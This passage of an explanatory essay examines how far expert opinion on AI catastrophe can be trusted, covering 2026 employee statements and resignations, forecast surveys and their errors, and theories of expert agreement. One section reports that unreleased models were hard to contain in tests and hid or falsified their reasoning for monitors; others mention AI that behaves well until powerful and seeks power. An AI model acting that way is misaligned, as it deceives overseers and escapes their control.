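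Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that, "to survive", people must coordinate to slow the race towards one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination. Sutskever agreed that the problem was real but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The statement therefore cannot be cited as over a thousand predictions of doom, since signatories such as Schulman did not express Gao's view.

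Others saw a consensus in it. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that "there is such strong consensus on this point". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that America's AI architects were converging on "a chilling consensus" that progress may soon demand a slowdown. Testing this requires knowing how many people could have signed, which the organisers do not state. The 1,386 signatories would be a majority only if the companies had fewer than 2,772 eligible employees between them. OpenAI alone employs several thousand people, so the signatories are a minority of all staff.

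The employees who signed may be a large minority of the researchers, since many of their colleagues work in sales, law and other jobs. They are also strikingly senior. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, disliked the policy or missed the email, so their silence is not evidence that they feel safe. Signing was not especially brave, because Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive.

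Critics doubted that companies wanted what their staff had asked for. In September the New York politician Alex Bores complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) thought that company heads might back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but that dismissing the danger on those grounds could be catastrophic.

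The other main objection was about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, and that "nothing else matters" if they pulled ahead. China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Bessent's objection applies most strongly to a pause by one country, but the signatories wanted an international effort because they thought no company or country could safely slow down alone.

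### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises his complaint more carefully than most headlines did. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

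*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that executives and senior researchers worded their views carefully for the press but expressed fear in private. He gave no numbers, and "could" covers a wide range of beliefs about how likely this is.

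The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risks low. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

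An estimate of 10 percent is not unusual among AI researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41 percent of those asked about the next 100 years put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. Hubinger's estimate stands out because it covers only ten years and only extinction. The survey therefore supports the claim that a large minority of the field sees a substantial risk, but not that they see one that large within ten years.

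Several others supported Coxon. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). That may be true inside AI companies, but AI Impacts found that highly cited conference authors were about as concerned as other authors. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher and former government official, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A former DeepMind employee added another warning on 14 September (CNA, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*).

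These are a few people, and several of them chose to work on safety because they already took the danger seriously. Coxon is a partial exception, because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His post had more than 150 million views, but that doesn't show how many researchers agree with it.

Some sceptics suspected a publicity campaign. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that the companies' warnings about their technology can look like a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt and told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere. Ng read the wave of posts that followed as a campaign, but Constantin found that people were imitating one another, with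 no sign of coordination. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan also counts against a publicity motive, since it would probably not reassure investors.

Others thought the warnings inferred too much from recent events. A senior Pentagon official dismissed them as a "doom loop". Artem Dinaburg, the chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents" and that better security might be a more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own subject. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the writer Andrew Sharp said he thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the debate after Coxon's post "absurd and irresponsible".

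### Staff who fear their own models

In November, the worry shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that "many employees" of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

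Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the companies' staff, and not all of them were necessarily employees. People who talk to reporters about a danger are also likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues. Mills gives no figure for "many", which could mean 50 people or half the research staff. In 2015 journalists generalised from a few calm researchers, and generalising from a few frightened ones calls for the same caution. At least some of these sources did have an advantage over the people quoted in 2015, because they were describing systems that already existed and that outsiders could not examine.

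Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Someone could also believe a particular model is unsafe to release without expecting extinction, for example because criminals might use it for cyberattacks. But one researcher made a broader argument, telling Mills that AI systems much smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then fail.

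In their replies, the companies did not dispute that their staff were worried. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

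## How well did the early claims predict later expert opinion?

Five claims made about AI or AI researchers between 2009 and 2016 can be checked against surveys and public statements from 2016 onwards. Sceptics made the first three in the table, and people who feared advanced AI made the other two.

| Claim | Opinion when made | Later opinion | AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real AI researcher is worried (press, 2015) | False | False | Not a claim about AI |
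| Radical outcomes are unlikely (AAAI panel, 2009) | True of most panelists, unknown for the field | Partly false by 2016 | Not yet testable |
| Superintelligence is more than 25 years off (Etzioni, 2016) | True | Probably still true in 2023 | Not yet testable |
| Leading researchers share the concern (Alexander, Dafoe and Russell, 2015–16) | True of some | True of more, but not all | Not a claim about AI |
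| Most researchers expect human-level AI within decades (Muehlhauser, 2014) | Not shown | True for "tasks", false for "occupations" | Not yet testable |

The claim that no real AI researcher was worried was already false in 2015, because Russell, McAllester and Legg had all given warnings by then. A milder claim, that most researchers were not alarmed, would probably have been right at the time, although journalists had no count to support it. It would also have held up better. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic.

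The 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion matched later opinion less well. AI Impacts later asked researchers who had published at AI conferences to judge the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who judged it in 2023, 29 percent thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. A majority therefore gave it at least an even chance, as a majority had in 2016. But few researchers expected a sudden jump. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 60 percent chance that they would within 30. The panelists would have been closer to later opinion if they had doubted only the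 speed of an intelligence explosion.

Etzioni's "more than 25 years" accurately described the AAAI fellows' views on superintelligence, and conference authors would probably have agreed with them as late as 2023. The combined forecast in that year's AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047. Superintelligence has to come later, so the forecast implied a less than even chance of it by 2041, when Etzioni's 25 years run out.

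The claim that leading researchers shared the concern about AI risk became much easier to defend after Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, though others, such as LeCun and Ng, never came to share it.

### What became of the 2009 panelists

Many of the 25 AAAI panel participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* later signed public letters or spoke to reporters, so their views can also be followed over time.

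| Later record | Panelists | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Horvitz, Selman, Mackworth, McIlraith, Wellman | 5 |
| Signed it, but already expected an intelligence explosion in 2009 | McAllester | 1 |
| Publicly rejected or kept a distance from existential worries | Dietterich, Etzioni, Ng, Stone | 4 |
| Signed the mild 2015 letter, with no clear statement since | Boden, Mitchell, Parkes | 3 |
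| On neither list of signatories | Boutilier, Cooper, Dean, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Rissland, Spears, Tambe, Thrun, Veloso, Waltz | 12 |

The names in the first two rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They include both co-chairs and the chair of the subgroup that considered loss of control.

Horvitz and Selman are the only two whose change of mind is well documented. Both were still playing down the danger of losing control of AI in early 2015, and both signed a one-sentence statement about extinction eight years later. McAllester's earlier views were already closer to that statement than theirs were. Mackworth, McIlraith and Wellman may also have changed their minds, but the panel's report did not record individual opinions, so they could equally have been among the panel's worried minority from the start.

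The four in the third row differ. Ng rejects the danger outright, and Etzioni played it down in 2016. Dietterich objected to AI Impacts' questions, which is not the same as giving a low estimate of the risk. Peter Stone of the University of Texas is the hardest to classify. He signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" But he told the reporter for *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He wanted more experience of how people use and misuse one model before companies built the next.

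Stone's case shows the risk of reading too much into a signature, and that risk is greater with the 2015 letter. Eight panelists appear among the prominent signatories that Russell and colleagues list, but so do LeCun and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who later dismissed Hinton's estimate of the risk. The letter also named the 2009 panel as an earlier project with similar motives, so a panelist could sign it without having changed their mind. Margaret Boden signed, and CSER also lists her as an adviser to its work on existential risk. Her advisory role shows that she thought the subject worth studying, but not how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

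On this evidence, five panelists probably grew more concerned, four did not, and the rest had either been concerned already or left no clear record. These counts are a poor basis for a conclusion about the whole field, because Horvitz and AAAI chose the 25 panelists. Searching public letters for later opinions also mostly finds people who agreed with the letters, and nobody has circulated an equally famous statement for researchers who think extinction is not a priority. A panelist's absence from the letters proves little. David Waltz, for example, died in 2012, before any of them existed. Because fifteen panelists have no clear record, the number who came to see extinction as a serious risk could be anything from 6 to about 20.

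### The record of older predictions

Whether expert opinion matched events is a separate question. People had been predicting AI for decades before these disputes, and in 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI*. They found that the predictions differed by decades. The most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check the prediction when the time comes.

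Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and this became the study's best-known result. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that the finding was wrong. The disagreement among predictions does not depend on that column, so it is still a good reason to distrust any single date. But the study doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

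### How the expected date moved

The small early surveys gave fairly near dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, such as 2050 at the Oxford conference in 2011 and 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. AI Impacts' first survey of conference authors gave a later date, 2061. The table shows how the date has changed since then, both for AI Impacts' usual definition, which covers every task, and for a second, which covers every occupation.

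| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50 percent date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that period. The addition of four publication venues to the 2023 survey explains little of the shift, because authors from the new and old venues differed by only about three months on this question. Grace and colleagues also checked respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and found a change much too large to be due to chance.

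The 2047 date is the year when the respondents' average probability of human-level AI reaches 50 percent. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each person's answers, showing how that person's probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The result does not prove that half of researchers expect human-level AI by 2047. For example, if three researchers put the chance by that year at 95, 45 and 10 percent, their average is 50 percent, although two of the three think it more likely not to happen by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both drawing the curves and combining them require judgement calls, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

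The same respondents changed their forecasts for narrower tasks much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 such tasks in both 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had revised their views task by task, one might expect the dates for these nearer milestones to have moved more. Some of the 13-year jump may reflect a general feeling that anything had become possible.

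A jump of that size also suggests that researchers had been surprised. If the 2022 forecast had properly accounted for how fast AI was improving, fourteen months of progress would not usually have cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, users' median date for a general AI system also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. Metaculus uses a different definition, so these years are not comparable with those in the table.

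### Tasks or occupations?

In 2023, respondents asked about tasks gave a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2116. This 69-year gap comes from the wording of the question, and it is far larger than the jump that made headlines. It is also hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines should be able to do every job by the time they can do every task better and more cheaply than people, or very soon after.

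Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, so no individual contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they mention two differences in the questions. Respondents who answered about tasks were first told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about surgery, or about the job hardest to automate, may well lead someone to give a later date for automating all occupations.

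AI Impacts tried a third approach, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. At the same pace, the median respondent's area would cover the rest in 19 years, or by about 2042. That is close to the answer for tasks but far from the answer for occupations. The check is rough because one area can reach human level long before AI as a whole does, and because most respondents thought progress was speeding up.

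This is why the scorecard lists a mixed result for the claim that most researchers expect human-level AI within decades. Muehlhauser relied on a survey in which most of the answers came from conferences on the subject. In later, much larger surveys, researchers' forecasts supported the claim if "human-level" means able to do every task, but the forecast date was roughly a century away if it means able to do every occupation. Sceptics and believers could therefore both quote the 2023 results accurately in support of their views.

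### Forecasts of particular abilities

Forecasts for narrower abilities are easier to check, because many of the dates have passed. The 2016 respondents did fairly well at first. In February 2023, one analyst judged that their median forecasts implied AI would have achieved nine narrow tasks by then, and that it had achieved ten. The analyst also calculated that the respondents had a Brier score of about 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The respondents would have scored worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later, so they had no strong bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

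That score depends on debatable judgments. Readers disagreed with the analyst about whether ChatGPT could write a history essay that would get high marks at school, and about whether AI had beaten the best human players of the computer game StarCraft. Such disagreements are hard to settle because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave a 90 percent chance that AI would beat the best players of Angry Birds by 2023. It apparently hadn't, but perhaps only because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

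The 2022 respondents' forecasts look worse. A few months after the survey, ChatGPT could do several of the tasks that they had expected to take years. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys put 15 further into the future than the 2016 group had. Many conference authors may not have kept up with what language models could already do, since publishing in one part of AI doesn't require following the rest.

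The largest error was in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and solve one without further human input. Respondents did not expect even odds of this until after 2047, later than their date for human-level AI. In November 2026 an AI model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians worked with the model, so the proof may not strictly have met the survey's condition, but even with a generous allowance for their help, the forecast was about two decades too late.

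The same survey included easier mathematical milestones. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, by about 2033, and to take longer to routinely think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is well beyond the standard of an ordinary paper in a top journal, but the journal milestone also requires AI to choose its own theorems, and a human posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859.

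Respondents also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and improve an open language model without help. Coding agents were doing work of this kind by late 2026, so those forecasts look about right or slightly cautious. Respondents' forecasts were more accurate for tasks like those AI systems could nearly do in 2023 than for tasks that seemed to need a rare human talent.

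### The persuasion tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters, who have a proven forecasting record, made forecasts, argued about them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Grace and colleagues report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters, 3 percent among AI specialists, 2 percent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among 15 experts on existential risk in general.

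The institute later checked the shorter-term forecasts and found that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the specialists had. Across the Olympiad and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of just under 10 percent, while the specialists had given them about 25 percent.

The institute's check found no link between individuals' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so the results don't show that the specialists' higher estimate of extinction risk is the better one. Four benchmarks are also a narrow test, because a person who underestimated the pace of language models in 2022 would probably get all four wrong for the same reason. The results do weaken one argument for the superforecasters' lower estimate, that people so good at predicting politics would be good at predicting AI too.

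### The expert panel and its correction

The Forecasting Research Institute started its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025 and is due to run it until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer questions with checkable outcomes each month, it should eventually give a much better record of who forecasts AI well than any of the surveys above.

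One early forecast about mathematics can already be checked. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. It happened about 14 years before the deadline. That doesn't make the 60 percent forecast a mistake, but people who expected it as early as 2026 would almost certainly have given more than 60 percent for 2040. The general public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

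The panel is also an example of how easily survey results can be misreported. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader noticed that the question had actually asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most closely matched each of three scenarios.

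The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23 percent despite thinking rapid progress has almost no chance. A scenario can also be the closest match without coming true, just as a forecast of heavy snow may be the closest of three forecasts to a day of sleet. The institute quickly and openly corrected its report in November 2025 to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. By then, others had repeated the figure as a probability, much as earlier writers had repeated Etzioni's poll as a finding about danger.

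### Why early arrival does not settle the question of danger

By late 2026, AI had reached several abilities sooner than researchers expected, and most of the errors in these forecasts were of this kind. People who had warned about advanced AI could fairly say that their critics had been too confident about having plenty of time, but the errors did not show that the warnings of catastrophe were right.

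Someone who gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 5 percent chance if it does, puts the overall risk at 4 percent. If recent progress persuaded them that superintelligence was certain to arrive, their estimate would rise only to 5 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement between Hinton and Ng concerns the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides very little evidence about that. Kurzweil expected superhuman machines early and welcomed them, and if they arrive on schedule, he will have been as right about the date as anyone who feared them.

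Expecting superintelligence sooner can still raise someone's estimate of the risk indirectly. Maria, the imaginary professor, thought that learning to control it would take about 30 years. If it arrives in ten years instead of 45, that research will be only a third finished, and she might reasonably raise her estimate from 5 percent to 10 or 20, because she already believed that such AI is dangerous without the research. LeCun, who thinks engineers will build safe goals into AI as a matter of course, can accept the same early date without changing his estimate.

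The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't help the sceptics much either. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful, so they too would not have expected a disaster by now. A decade without one therefore neither refutes nor supports their argument.

The dates for human-level AI may not be the right ones to watch. A reader of the 2023 results from AI Impacts argued that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every job, so forecasts of those milestones are little help in judging how close the danger is. Such an AI might be excellent at hacking or biology but very bad at plumbing.

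Forecasts about how AI systems behave are more relevant to the danger than forecasts about what they can do, and AI Impacts collected a few in 2023. About 61 percent of respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn a typical leading system's true reasons for a choice. Respondents also considered 11 traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. The first forecast looks sound so far, given the November 2026 reports of unreleased models that hid their reasoning. The second has 17 years left, and it bears much more directly on the dispute than any mathematics problem does.

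## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

Past forecasts do little to show who is right about the danger of AI, so most people have to decide whom to trust on other grounds. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

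Goldman also distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and what prominent people in the field make of it. Nobody can yet show expertise on AI catastrophe in the strong sense, because nobody knows the answer. Safety researchers are the clearest experts in the weak sense. Many conference authors are not experts in this sense, since most people in Field's study had at most heard the name of a central idea in the dispute.

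### Choosing between rival experts

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks they can still learn from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. In 2016, a reader who knew nothing about AI could see that Etzioni never answered the charge that his poll had not asked about risk. That was a good reason to trust Dafoe and Russell about the poll, though not necessarily about AI. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing much. A later critic objected that applying such tests reliably takes expertise, and a novice may indeed mistake an empty rebuttal for a good one.

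Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. The Turing Award shows that other computer scientists admire the work of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on neural networks, but it doesn't certify their judgement about human extinction, on which the three disagree. A layperson can use experts' interests and biases to choose between them only when one side's are clearly worse, and both sides of this dispute have some.

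Track records may be the best evidence, according to Goldman. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise to people who can't follow the calculations. Predictions about what AI will be able to do can be checked in the same way. A prediction of extinction can't be, because nobody would be left to check it, and a prediction that AI will be safe remains unconfirmed for as long as people keep building more powerful systems.

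### When numbers count

The number of experts on each side is the easiest of the five to find out and the easiest to misread. Learning that an expert believes a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that she would believe it if it were true divided by the chance that she would believe it if it were false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an expert is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Her belief raises the odds to 2 to 1. If ten such experts reach the same opinion independently, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

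Now suppose that the second expert, Y, tends to agree with the first, X. Goldman shows that Y's opinion should then multiply the odds by

P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y copies X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

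Experts can meet this condition even if they talk to one another. Y might run a separate experiment, or might listen to X's reasons, look hard for flaws and agree after finding none. The AAAI panel's months of discussion could therefore have made its members' agreement stronger or weaker evidence, depending on whether they tested one another's reasons or deferred to the most senior members. Repetition in the press is a simpler case, because anyone who read Ng's dismissal of evil AI in Fusion and again on Marginal Revolution had still heard from only one researcher. Goldman compares this to a rumour, which becomes no more credible when a third and fourth person repeat it.

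A small group can even outweigh a large one. Suppose a teacher and 20 followers who always copy the teacher's opinion accept a claim, while three researchers who worked separately reject it. Suppose also that each person's opinion, taken alone, would shift the odds by a factor of two. The teacher and followers together double the odds once, and the three researchers halve them three times, so the odds end up at a quarter of where they began.

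The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent unless there is reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle, arguing that it is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible weakness is that the proof takes for granted who follows whom. People choose their teachers, and if careful people tend to choose reliable ones, a large following among careful people is some evidence that a teacher is reliable.

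### What 80 opinions are worth

Most researchers are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. A standard formula from statistics covers the cases in between. Suppose n people each estimate a number, such as the year when superintelligence will arrive, and the average correlation between their errors is r. If r is 0, one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is then about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

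n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, meaning average squared errors. If one person's estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. If people's errors have correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each person's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate.

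Etzioni's poll had 80 respondents. If each had named a year, and the correlation r between their answers were 0.3, the answers would have counted as 80 ÷ (1 + 79 × 0.3), or about 3 independent opinions. A larger poll would hardly have helped, because the result approaches 1 ÷ r, here 3.3, as the number of respondents grows. At the same correlation, even the 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would count as fewer than four independent opinions. Reducing the correlation helps far more. With r at 0.05, Etzioni's 80 respondents would have counted as about 16.

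The calculation assumes that everyone's errors are about equally large, that the estimates are simply averaged, and that the field does not consistently lean towards early or late dates. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate r from a single survey question, because an error that all respondents share moves their answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. Measuring it would take many questions with known answers. Specialists and superforecasters erred in the same direction on the four AI benchmarks in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, but this is only weak evidence that shared errors are common.

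A large sample still helps show what researchers think. With 2,778 respondents, the survey can estimate the opinions of people willing to answer far more precisely than it could with 80. But the respondents may share a mistake about AI, and surveying more people from the same field would not correct it.

### Practice and feedback

Experts who are independent of one another can still all lack the relevant skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

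Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires surroundings regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Long-term political forecasting does not meet these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the people, since history on that scale is too complex to forecast.

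AI researchers meet both conditions in part of their work. Someone who trains models finds out within days or weeks whether a change helped, and does this repeatedly for years. Predicting what AI will be able to do next year is harder, but there are trends to study and the answer comes soon. Predicting AI's effect on humanity over several decades requires predicting governments, companies and wars as well as machines, which is close to the task Tetlock's specialists did poorly at. Nobody has had the chance to practise predicting an existential catastrophe.

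Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at detecting fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide. This is a reason to be equally cautious about LeCun's complete lack of worry and other people's certainty of disaster.

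Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century docter who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. If Yudkowsky and colleagues are right that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was powerful, years of work with obedient systems would mislead researchers too. But that premise is itself part of the dispute, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that at least some bad behaviour appears early.

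These conditions apply only to intuition. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2130 from a well-tested theory rather than from practice. There is no comparable theory of how superintelligence would behave, but a researcher's worked-out argument still deserves more attention than a number entered during a 16-minute survey. Statistical rules can also replace intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which simple rules beat human judges in about half the studies and lost in only eight. However, such rules need data from many similar past cases, which don't exist for superintelligence.

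### Should people defer to experts at all?

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who was studying catastrophic biological risks, defended a strong form of what he called epistemic modesty. He argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally reliable person, and less than that of an expert. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. Adam thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40 percent. An outsider who knew only this would estimate 60 percent, and over 10,000 such trees, averaging would be more accurate than always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam has no more reason than the outsider to favour Adam's estimate, so he should also say 60 percent.

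Lewis added that larger groups do better still, since the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. This is true if the guesses are independent, but if the correlation r between their errors is 0.3, the average still has more than half the error of a single guess. Lewis knows that independence matters and gives little weight to the popularity of belief in God, partly because believers influence one another.

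In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against modesty and says that how far to trust an institution depends on its incentives. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make a fortune by correcting the price, so an amateur who thinks he has found one should doubt himself. The governors of Japan's central bank, by contrast, earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky therefore felt free to believe bloggers who said the bank was creating too little money. The bank reversed course under new leadership, and real growth rose to 2.3 percent. This is weak support for his method, since he admits to cherry-picking the example and one growth figure can have many causes. Nobel laureates had made the same criticism of the bank, so Yudkowsky was siding with some experts against others.

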